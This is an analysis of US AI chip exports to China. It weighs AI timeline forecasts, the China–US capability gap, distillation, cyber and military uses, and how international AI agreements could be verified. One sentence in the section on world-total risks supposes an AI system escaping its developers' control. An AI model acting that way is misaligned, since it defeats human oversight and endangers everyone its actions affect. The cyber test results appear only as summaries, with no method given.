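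Several forecasters brought forward their dates for transformative AI in November 2026, after METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a study of Anthropic's research. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it.

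This is strong evidence against the plateau that Brookings described in February, but weaker evidence about when transformative AI will arrive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes METR's warnings that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months but had little confidence in that finding. Outsiders can't check most of the evidence because Anthropic redacted it.

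The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changed its dates the most. It uses three milestones:

- **Automated Coder:** the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher:** a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human research team without AI.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI:** AI is better than the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

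In April, Daniel Kokotajlo, a founder of the AI Futures Project, moved his median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, he put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher arriving before 2029 at 50 percent. After METR's study, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and they put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI arriving before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026).

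The group estimated the date in several ways. Extending the recent trend in AI's "research taste", or skill at choosing which experiments to run, gave a date in the second half of 2027. Extending workers' own reports of how much AI speeds them up gave mid-2028. The group's full model gave February 2027 when limited to runs that matched METR's estimate. Several of the methods use figures from Anthropic, so they could all be wrong for the same reason. Before the study, even the group's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4 percent chance of such a large acceleration by November, which suggests either that the model was wrong or that METR's estimate is too high.

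These forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace in September, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. If these companies do slow down, the milestones will arrive later than forecast.

Other writers were more cautious. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent, but would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argued that AI does much worse on messy real work than on benchmarks, citing data from inside OpenAI and Google. Between June and October, the length of research tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly than such forecasts predicted. Naam used little or no Anthropic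 data, so he and METR may both be right about different companies or kinds of work.

Larger panels give later dates, and they often define the event more strictly. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports that the institute's panel defines AGI as AI that outperforms the top tenth of experts on 90 percent of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The panel's median date is 2050, assuming AGI arrives this century. The institute ran the survey in April and May, half a year before METR published its findings. Lee contrasts this forecast with the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026*, which predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, so nobody will be able to say for certain whether the prediction came true.

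The wording of a forecasting question can change the answer by decades. AI Impacts, a research group, asked 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast was a 10 percent chance by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047. On the question of when every occupation would become fully automatable, the 50 percent date was 2116. The forecasting website Metaculus has one question about "weakly general" AI and another about a fully general system, which must also be able to assemble a model car with a robot.

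| Forecaster | When | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halstead, AI Futures Project | August 2026 | Automated Coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | April–May 2026 | AGI, with a limit on cost | median 2050 |
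| AI Impacts survey | 2023 | machines better and cheaper at every task | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
| AI Impacts survey | 2023 | every occupation automatable | 50% by 2116 |

Recent experience favours the earlier forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it the most, experts underestimated it by less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. This is a reason not to treat 2050 as a safe date for planning, although a good record over 18 months doesn't show that anyone can forecast reliably that far ahead.

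### Combining the date with the shrinking share

Nobody knows the arrival date, so an estimate of how much a sale will matter should include every year in which AI might arrive. For each year, multiply the chance of arrival in that year by the share of the stock that the sold chips would make up at the time, and then add up the results:

Expected share = sum over years t of p × (1 − p)ᵗ⁻¹ × s ÷ gᵗ

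Here p is the chance that transformative AI arrives in a given year if it hasn't already, s is the chips' initial share of the stock, and g is the stock's yearly growth factor. Each year's term equals the previous one multiplied by (1 − p) ÷ g, because the chance that transformative AI hasn't arrived yet falls while the stock keeps growing.

Suppose the chance of arrival is 10 percent a year. If the stock triples every year, each term is 0.3 times the previous one (0.9 ÷ 3), and the first three years account for about 97 percent of the total (1 − 0.3³). If the stock grows 1.5-fold a year, each term is 0.6 times the previous one (0.9 ÷ 1.5), and the first three years account for about 78 percent (1 − 0.6³).

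| Year after the sale | Part of the total, stock grows 3× a year | Part of the total, stock grows 1.5× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 2 | 21% | 24% |
| 3 | 6% | 14% |
| All later years | 3% | 22% |

If transformative AI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each year, the median arrival date is in the seventh year, when hardly any of the total is left. The probability of an early arrival therefore matters most for a single sale, and a median gives little information about that probability.

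Three hypothetical forecasters show how misleading the median arrival date can be. Alice gives transformative AI a 10 percent chance of arriving each year. Ben gives it 1 percent in each of the first three years and 12 percent in each of the next four. Carla gives it a 20 percent chance of arriving within three years but expects a long wait if it doesn't. The table applies their forecasts to a sale of a million H200s at the end of 2026, whose share starts at 6.7 percent of the world stock and 36 percent of China's.

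| Forecaster | Chance of arrival by end of 2029 | Median date | Expected share of world stock (grows 3× a year) | Expected size relative to Chinese stock (grows 1.5× a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 27% | 2033 | 0.32% | 6.0% |
| Ben | 3% | 2033 | 0.05% | 2.7% |
| Carla | 20% | 2049 | 0.22% | 3.7% |

Alice and Ben have the same median, but the sale's expected share of world compute is nearly seven times as large on Alice's forecast as on Ben's. Carla has more reason than Ben to care about the sale, even though her median is 16 years later. Someone who cites a median of 2050 to dismiss chip sales still has to explain why transformative AI is very unlikely to arrive before 2030.

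Some published forecasts put much of their probability in the early years. Halstead's numbers imply that the chance of an Automated Coder arriving is about 24 percent a year until 2030 and then about 13 percent a year until 2035. But an Automated Coder is a much narrower milestone than transformative AI.

The calculation also overstates the chips' contribution by counting them as useful from the first year. If buyers need that year to install the chips and train a model, the first row of the earlier table should be excluded. Alice's expected share of the world stock then falls from 0.32 to 0.10 percent, and the figure relative to China's stock falls from 6.0 to 3.6 percent. A sale at the end of 2026 would matter most if transformative AI arrived in about 2028 to 2030, late enough for the chips to contribute and early enough for them to make up a noticeable part of China's compute.

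The formula also treats a chip's strategic value as proportional to its share of the stock, but a shipment could matter more than that if it lets one company reach the number of chips needed for a leading model. The formula covers only a single sale, not a policy that gives China a fixed share of each year's new chips.

### Gains that outlast the chips

Compute used long before transformative AI arrives also matters, because its benefits outlast the chips. Developers use chips to test ideas, serve paying customers and train staff. They also use them to build models that help with the next round of research, and METR's study is the best evidence so far that this help can be large.

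Suppose one developer gets an AI research assistant that makes it progress 1.7 times as fast, which is how Lifland and colleagues interpret METR's result. A competitor gets an equally good assistant seven months later. In those seven months, the first developer makes nearly 12 months' worth of progress at the old pace, and the competitor makes seven. The first developer gains a lead of about five months, which it keeps even if it scraps the chips that trained the assistant. The lead can grow if the faster progress also produces a better assistant.

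How long such a lead lasts depends on how easily competitors can copy the work. Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman treat this as a basic uncertainty about AI in an essay republished as Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They write that some people expect rivals to imitate breakthroughs quickly, while others expect catching up to become slower and more expensive. If the second group is right, compute that helps a developer get ahead early could matter for many years.

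So far, Chinese developers have usually caught up within months. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project put China about seven months behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and guessed that China had about 12 percent of the world's compute. *Drawing The Geopolitical Boundaries Around AI* (Sehgal and Harrison, 2025) cites a finding that a double-digit gap in benchmark scores in 2023 had nearly closed in 2024. Chatham House attributed DeepSeek's success with a cheap model to better memory management and synthetic (AI-generated) training data.

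The seven-month figure measures how far behind Chinese models are, and it may not indicate how long a single discovery stays exclusive. Chinese developers might copy some methods in weeks and never learn of others. The comparison also covers public models, while METR's figures include models that Anthropic had not released, so the true gap between the best American and Chinese systems may be longer. If American progress has doubled in speed, a seven-month gap now contains about as much progress as 14 months did before.

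Anthropic seems to think that competitors could copy some of its gains. It told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that publishing the details risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. The company also had commercial reasons to keep the details secret. Secrecy may not last, since Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training method for a Superhuman AI Researcher, and perhaps the model itself.

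If methods leak easily, early access to compute gives a smaller lasting advantage, but the chips each side holds shortly before transformative AI arrives matter more. Two developers with the same stolen or published method will get different results if one can run ten times as many experiments. Easy copying therefore weakens the case for worrying about early chip sales and strengthens the case for controlling chips in that later period.

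For a Chinese developer that is behind, extra chips mostly bring forward gains that it would later have copied anyway, so their benefit fades over time. If the remaining benefit halved every seven months, about 3 percent would be left after three years. If it halved every two years, 35 percent would be left. These rates are invented, but across this range the lasting effect of a sale could be anywhere from trivial to larger than the chips' remaining share of China's chip stock.

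Revenue probably helps Chinese companies acquire compute less than it helps American ones. An American developer can use its compute to earn money and then buy more chips. Under export controls, a Chinese developer may have the money and still be unable to buy them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that "money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was the ban on advanced chips. More customers would still help Chinese companies raise money and pay for scarce domestic chips.

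Experienced staff may be more important. Engineers who have run a job on tens of thousands of chips know how such jobs fail, and they can use that knowledge on the next generation of hardware or take it to another company. A sale that gives several Chinese companies their first very large clusters could therefore have effects that a count of chips would not measure, though the size of those effects is hard to estimate.

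### Sales that keep buyers dependent

Supporters of exports also argue that sales have lasting effects, because a customer who builds software, data centres and habits around American chips will find it expensive to leave. Winter-Levy describes the same reasoning for other countries, where the first supplier of cloud services may keep its customers because switching is costly. Industry sources gave this as one reason for Microsoft's partnership with G42 in the Emirates. Sehgal and Harrison apply the argument to China, saying that developers with enough American compute feel less pressure to develop alternatives.

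This is hard to reconcile with the claim that current sales don't matter. If selling chips in 2026 can slow Huawei in 2035, 2026 sales have effects that outlast the hardware. Anyone who counts that lasting benefit to the United States should also count the research, staff and customers that Chinese companies gain from the chips. The two effects could still differ in size, and a later arrival date for transformative AI strengthens the case for sales, because Chinese dependence on American chips takes years to build, while the benefit to China of any one shipment fades.

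The case for dependence is stronger outside China. Beijing has limited imports of American chips even when Chinese companies wanted them, and Sehgal and Harrison themselves think China's self-sufficiency in chips, which they put at 25 percent in 2025, up from 15 percent in 2019, looks inevitable. The governments of Malaysia and Brazil are not trying to build a replacement for Nvidia, so a data-centre operator there may stay with whichever supplier it starts with.

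Customers also need to believe that deliveries will continue. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) relayed a report on 28 November that Nvidia had stopped sending AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia after the US tightened its rules. A short halt while companies apply for licences might do little damage, but a long one would give operators there a reason to try Huawei's chips. Huawei has few chips to spare now, so the risk of losing these customers is greatest in the 2030s.

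## Security assessments: which risks depend on a rival's compute and which on the world's total

Chips affect national security through the models they train and run. A rival with more chips can build better models, run existing ones for more users and more missions, or both. The effect on model quality is harder to estimate, because Chinese developers have stayed within months of American ones while using a small fraction of the compute.

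### How far behind Chinese models are

Analysts usually measure the gap between Chinese and American models by finding when an American model first did as well as the best Chinese one, then counting the months between the two releases. Many compare open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with closed ones. This also roughly compares the two countries, since the best open models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American.

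In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its October 2025 estimate was about three months, according to *Open-weight models*. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a larger gap in its April 2026 tests, where DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models.

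CAISI treats models like students sitting the same exam. Each model has an ability, θ, and each question has a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model gets the question right is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI estimated the abilities of 35 models and the difficulty of 16 benchmarks by finding the values that best fitted the models' results. By this measure, DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months old. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro looked as good as models only two months old.

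The measured gap therefore depends heavily on the test. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96 percent. On PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, they scored 44 and 78 percent. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models*, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also warned that outsiders often run Chinese models through third-party hosts, whose faults could make the models look worse. Faulty hosting probably doesn't explain CAISI's result, because CAISI ran the model itself and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores.

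Gaps in test scores can give a different impression from gaps in months. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported Bloomberg Intelligence's figure of 6 percent for June, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state-run China Daily, put the gap at about 3 percent in October. A month later, the best Chinese model scored 47 on another widely used index and the best American model scored 65, a gap of 28 percent. Scores bunch together when a test becomes easy for every model, and adding harder questions spreads them out again.

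The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models' hacking skills separately. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put open models four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. On short tasks, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier, and in simulated attacks on whole networks it matched a model almost seven months older. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

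The gap may now be growing. On 27 November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* forecast that it could reach nine months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the American lead to allow for unreleased models.

### Why sixteen times the compute gives a lead of only months

ChinaTalk relays an IFP estimate that the leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the leading Chinese ones, including what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capability has grown with compute in the past, IFP calculated that this should give a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings. If each doubling is worth the same amount of time, then

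Lead in months = 3.25 × log₂(US compute ÷ Chinese compute)

This simplifies IFP's estimate, but it shows why a compute gap looks much larger than the capability gap it produces. If Chinese developers doubled their compute, the expected lead would fall from 13 months to just under 10, rather than halving.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of how the hypothetical sale of a million H200s would affect the American lead. The chips would add 36 percent to ChinaTalk's April estimate of the compute accessible to China, or 22 percent to IFP's higher estimate. If every Chinese developer's compute grew by that percentage, the expected lead would shrink by about six weeks using ChinaTalk's estimate or four using IFP's. CSIS argued, however, that national totals matter less than the compute one laboratory can concentrate. The formula implies that a company that used the chips to quadruple its own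 compute would gain six and a half months.

The measured lead is shorter than 13 months, and copying is probably the main reason. IFP estimates that distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one, shortens China's lag by about six and a half months. A developer a few months behind can also buy training data after its price has dropped, read about methods that worked, or steal them. ChinaTalk thinks the full benefit of following is somewhat larger than IFP's estimate.

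In September 2026, Anthropic said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot has denied that copying explains the performance of its Kimi K3 model, and credits changes to the model's design.

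Kimi K3's test results offer some indirect evidence of copying. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it far behind American models at hacking, although it did well on general benchmarks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* points out that Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so a developer copying Claude would collect few examples of that skill. But Moonshot may instead have put less effort into training the model for hacking.

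Efficiency is the other common explanation. Chatham House argued that Chinese laboratories work around hardware limits and that better algorithms are increasingly important. Chinese developers have found important ways to save compute, but American developers can use them too. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, whom ChinaTalk cites, sees little reason to expect companies with less compute to find such methods faster, since they can run fewer experiments.

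One side may also be able to serve far more people than the other even when their best models are close in quality. According to Asia Society, Zhipu had to cap daily new sign-ups for its coding product at 20 percent of the earlier number after demand overwhelmed its servers. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. Even if an H200 does little to improve the best Chinese model, it can help the model's developer win customers abroad, or it can free a Huawei chip for export.

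Chinese developers have started to report that shortages are delaying new models as well. A person who knows Moonshot's operations told Reuters that the company expects the gap between major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas compute. Capacity inside China couldn't make up the difference, and Kimi K4 might not appear until the middle of 2027. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) relays a report that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive for developing Kimi K3. Zhipu missed its November date for GLM-5.5, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation, and it expected the new chip rule to delay the model further.

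These accounts come from unnamed insiders, and a company that wants Beijing to allow more H200 imports has reason to stress its shortage. They are still specific enough to check in 2027. If Kimi K4 is released on its old schedule without overseas chips, compute mattered less than Moonshot thought.

### Military and intelligence use

The Chinese military buys AI tools built on commercial models. IAPS cites researchers who found dozens of military tenders for tools based on DeepSeek's models. Procurement records show that the military is interested in using AI for command and control, surveillance, battlefield decisions and deepfakes for psychological operations.

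Extra compute helps a military in two ways. A commercial developer can build a better model, which the military then uses, and the military or its contractors can run more copies of it. An intelligence agency that wants to read millions of intercepted messages a day needs many chips for inference, even if the model is a year old. No public source shows how much compute China's military uses.

Washington approved H200 sales to some companies whose ties worried American officials. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* summarizes a New York Times investigation of one of them, New Matrix. Reporters found its listed office near Beijing empty, and the property managers had no record of the company. Corporate records tie its owners to a private equity firm that the US government restricted in 2024, and two analysts thought New Matrix might be a front.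 Two other approved buyers, Baidu and BYD, reportedly have links to China's military.

The investigation found weak screening but no chips being used for military work. Ownership ties don't prove military use, and few of the licensed chips had reached mainland China by November.

Checking the use of a chip after delivery would be much harder than screening its buyer. IAPS describes three obstacles:

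- An exporter can't confirm that chips stay where the buyer said they would be.
- It can't make sure that a Chinese cloud company screens its own customers.
- Even if it could do both, it couldn't monitor what the chips calculate.

The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress in spring 2026, would require companies to verify the location of exported chips. This would help detect diversion, such as a chip meant for Singapore that ends up in Shenzhen, but it wouldn't stop a chip licensed for use in Shenzhen from running a military program there.

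A rival's military can download an open model that a civilian company trained on legally imported chips, so the company can contribute to a military system while obeying every condition of its licence. Limits on who may buy chips therefore give less protection than limits on how many chips enter the rival country.

### Cyber operations

A single attack needs very little compute. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had written working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each. The model derived the attacks from security fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users.

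Attacks on whole networks are also cheap to attempt. AISI tests models on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 computers and 32 steps from first access to full success, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. At the developers' listed prices, a long attempt costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Even at $46, one attempt on each of 10,000 such networks would cost about $460,000, a small sum for a government.

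Model quality is a much tighter limit. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 step 17 and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten tries, while the two most reliable American models did so six and seven times. The test network has no active defenders, so a real attack would be harder. In a separate test on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser, the best American models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average and Kimi K3 in none.

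For now, extra compute in China probably increases the cyber threat more by improving Chinese models than by running more attacks. This could change if successful operations start to need thousands of agents working for weeks. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks during the tests, and users of an open model can remove its safeguards. Criminals and other governments therefore get the same tool once the developer publishes the weights.

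AISI regards the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to find and fix weaknesses using the best closed models. A chip sale that brings the next Chinese model forward by six weeks would shorten that time by six weeks.

### A lead that leaves time for caution

Some people who worry about the safety of advanced AI want the United States to have a large lead so that its companies can slow down. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes this argument from Dario Amodei's September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Amodei wrote that if American companies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will overtake them. He wanted to keep that lead "as large as possible, to give us the breathing room we need". The passages Qian quotes don't mention chips, but people she met in Washington told her that stricter export controls and measures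 against distillation would make the country more comfortable with slowing down.

On this argument, selling a million H200s to China would shorten the time available for caution by four to six weeks, reducing a seven-month lead to about five and a half or six months.

ChinaTalk argues that the United States could slow down more safely than most people assume. Compute has diminishing returns, so American developers would lose less ground than expected by giving up some of it. By the formula above, halving their compute would set them back about three months. Chinese developers would also have less to copy. If American companies spent an extra six months testing new models before release, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to learn from them, and the gap might hardly change.

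American delays slow China only as long as copying remains a large part of Chinese progress. The new safeguards against distillation should lengthen the American lead, but later American delays would slow China less as a result.

Qian has a different objection, which is that a country that always wants a larger lead will never decide it is far enough ahead to slow down. She asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar, used similar numbers to argue for speed. According to 80,000 Hours, he said the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts".

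Controls can therefore preserve the option of slowing down, but they don't require anyone to slow down. American companies would still compete with one another even with a lead over China.

### Risks that grow with the world's total

Other risks depend less on who owns the chips. An AI system that escapes its developers' control could do harm whether an American or a Chinese company built it, and more compute in the world could bring such systems sooner.

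One sale has very little effect on timing. If a million H200s were all extra chips, they would add about 2 percent to the world stock projected for the end of 2026. If the leading developers' compute rose by the same percentage, they would reach any given capability about three days sooner, according to the formula. If the H200s were newly made and displaced B200s, world compute would fall and developers would reach that capability about two days later. A lasting 5 percent increase in world compute would bring the date forward by roughly a week. The same million H200s could shorten China's lag by weeks, because they are a far larger part of China's stock than of the world's.

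The number of organisations able to train a dangerous model depends more on how chips are distributed than on the world's total. G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia each have permission to buy 8 to 12 times as many Blackwell chips as Unemployment Labs estimated for some leading Chinese training clusters. Those estimates are rough, and training also requires skilled staff and data. Even so, a sale that barely changes the world's total can give a new country enough hardware to train a model near the frontier.

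A group that can download a capable open model needs far fewer chips to adapt and run it than it would need to train one. Keeping chips concentrated therefore limits who can build the next generation of models but does little to limit who can use those already published.

### Checking a later agreement

If governments agree to limit AI development, each will want to know whether the others are complying. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend starting with the chips. Few factories make them, so inspectors could count them there and track them afterwards. Looking for hidden data centres is less reliable, especially if a developer can link many small sites to train one model.

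CSIS gives a reason to expect hidden data centres in China. It thinks the weaker side in a competition will try to conceal its strength, for example by putting large clusters of chips in aluminium smelters or near dams, where heavy electricity use looks normal.

Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras. Servers around the world could also check a chip's location by timing its replies to their signals, since a fast reply means the chip must be nearby. This needs a secret key inside the chip, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the location.

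Proving that known chips are not training a forbidden model is harder. One proposal is to restrict the links between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to one another and a very slow link to everything else. The slow link could carry users' questions and the model's answers, but not the constant exchange of results in a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think this needs only small changes to existing technology, whereas many of the other methods they review need years of research.

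Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, describe a more ambitious system. A small tamper-resistant processor would sit beside each AI chip and confirm what the chip had done. Every side would have to trust the factories that made these processors, so inspectors would take random samples apart. If they test a share p of the processors and someone has tampered with n of them, the chance of catching at least one is

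Chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Testing one chip in a thousand would catch a batch of 1,000 compromised chips 63 percent of the time. It would almost certainly catch a batch of 5,000, but would miss a batch of 100 about nine times in ten. A cheater could use a few compromised chips to run or adapt a model illegally, but would need many to train a leading model.

Aarne and Petrie say that inspectors would have to register and monitor chips sold before such a system exists, because a country could otherwise use a stockpile of them to train models in secret. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could fit one version of the extra processor to existing chips, though they would need physical access to them. The H200s already licensed for China would need one of these measures. A hidden cluster of 100,000 H200s could train a forbidden model if the agreed limit were low enough, even when these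 chips are only a tiny part of the world's stock.

Export controls can make an agreement easier to verify by keeping most chips in a few countries, so fewer governments have to take part. They can also make verification harder. A licensed H200 leaves a record of its maker and buyer, but a smuggled one may disappear from the records. If controls lead China to make more of its own chips, an agreement will need inspectors inside Chinese factories, and Beijing may refuse them. A small number of recorded sales could be better for verification than a larger number of smuggled chips, although no one knows how far legal sales would reduce smuggling.

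### Where each kind of export falls

The table sorts exports by their effect on world compute and on China's share of it, based on what each sale displaces. It counts rented chips as part of China's share.

| | China's share rises | China's share falls or stays level |
|---|---|---|
| **World compute rises** | H20s or H200s from old stock that no other buyer wants, sold to China | New chips for a powered site in the Gulf that would have sat idle in America |
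| **World compute falls or stays level** | New H200s for China that displace B200s; Blackwells for China during a shortage; chips for Malaysian sites with Chinese tenants; smuggled chips | New chips for the Gulf that an American buyer could have used at once |

A sale can lower world compute and still increase the risk to the United States. If making H200s for China displaces enough B200s, China's compute rises while the world's total falls. Dangerous AI might then arrive slightly later, but Chinese developers would be less far behind American ones when it did.

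The reverse can happen when chips go to the Gulf instead of sitting idle in America until electricity is available. World compute rises, and China's share falls slightly if the operator keeps Chinese customers out. America keeps its lead over China, but the world has more compute for training dangerous systems, and possibly one more country able to train them.

People who mainly fear AI that nobody controls would prefer the bottom row, and people who mainly fear China would prefer the right-hand column. They agree only on the bottom right cell, where exports have little effect on either quantity.

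If Washington blocks the sale of old H200s, world compute and China's share of it will both be lower than if it had allowed the sale. The rule on remote access reduces China's share, and may also have lowered world compute for a time. Nvidia said other customers were taking up most of the chips, but Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reported excess capacity in Asia in late November.

### Is compute the right measure?

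Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, argue that American policy wrongly treats the danger of an AI system as proportional to the compute used to train it. Ukraine's military uses models with millions of parameters, about a thousandth the size of the smallest large language models. These models run on Nvidia Jetson Orins, small computers roughly a fourteenth as powerful as an H200. A program trained on the Chinese-made Zhousidun dataset can find radar and missile parts on American and allied destroyers, and this doesn't require a frontier model either.

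Gupta and Reddie are right about these weapons. Limits on H200s will not stop a drone from recognising a tank, and a government that treats chip controls as its whole policy on military AI will miss much of the threat. They propose judging systems by what they can do and what their owners intend, with regular tests of dangerous abilities. They also argue that a computing-power threshold is easy to renegotiate when business interests change, and the history of the H20 and H200 supports this.

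But the same evidence doesn't show that compute is unimportant for other military work. Larger and newer models got much further in the simulated network attack, and the Chinese military's tenders show that it wants large language models as well as small targeting programs. Gupta and Reddie also cite strong Chinese models trained on American chips that complied with the export rules. Those chips were still capable, so the models are better evidence of loose limits than of compute being unimportant.

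Chatham House argues more broadly that chips are no longer a lasting chokepoint, because of smuggling, better algorithms and the growing importance of putting AI to use. It favours several layers of control, including limits on who can use powerful models through the cloud. The delays that Moonshot and Zhipu expect suggest that chips were still a constraint in late 2026, but both companies were also losing access to American models they could learn from, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. The delays also don't show that the chip constraint will last into the 2030s.

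### Influence and the risk of conflict

Supporters of sales say that China's dependence on American chips gives Washington influence. The events of November 2026 partly support them. A single American rule threatened to double the time between Moonshot's models, but that influence came from Moonshot's dependence on Nvidia chips it rented in other countries, not from chips it owned in China.

Using this kind of influence also reduces it. Since the rule came out, Moonshot has tried harder to rent chips in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training. DeepSeek is adapting its software to Huawei's chips.

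Others hold that controls make conflict more likely. Asia Society describes critics who blame the controls for China's restrictions on rare earths, though it rejects the critics' case for looser rules. A more serious worry is that a government expecting to fall permanently behind might sabotage its rival's data centres or move against Taiwan while it still can. If China can't buy the most advanced chips made in Taiwan, it also has less to lose from a war that stops their production.

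There is little direct evidence for or against this. China's restrictions on minerals show that Beijing can retaliate, but after the November rules it extended a pause on some of those restrictions, and the two presidents met within days. A few calm weeks can't show how Beijing would respond if it believed American companies were close to a decisive breakthrough. The danger would be greatest in that situation, and a policy of maximizing the American lead makes that situation more likely. Selling China enough chips to keep up would ease Beijing's fear of such a breakthrough, but it would also shorten the lead that might let American developers slow down.
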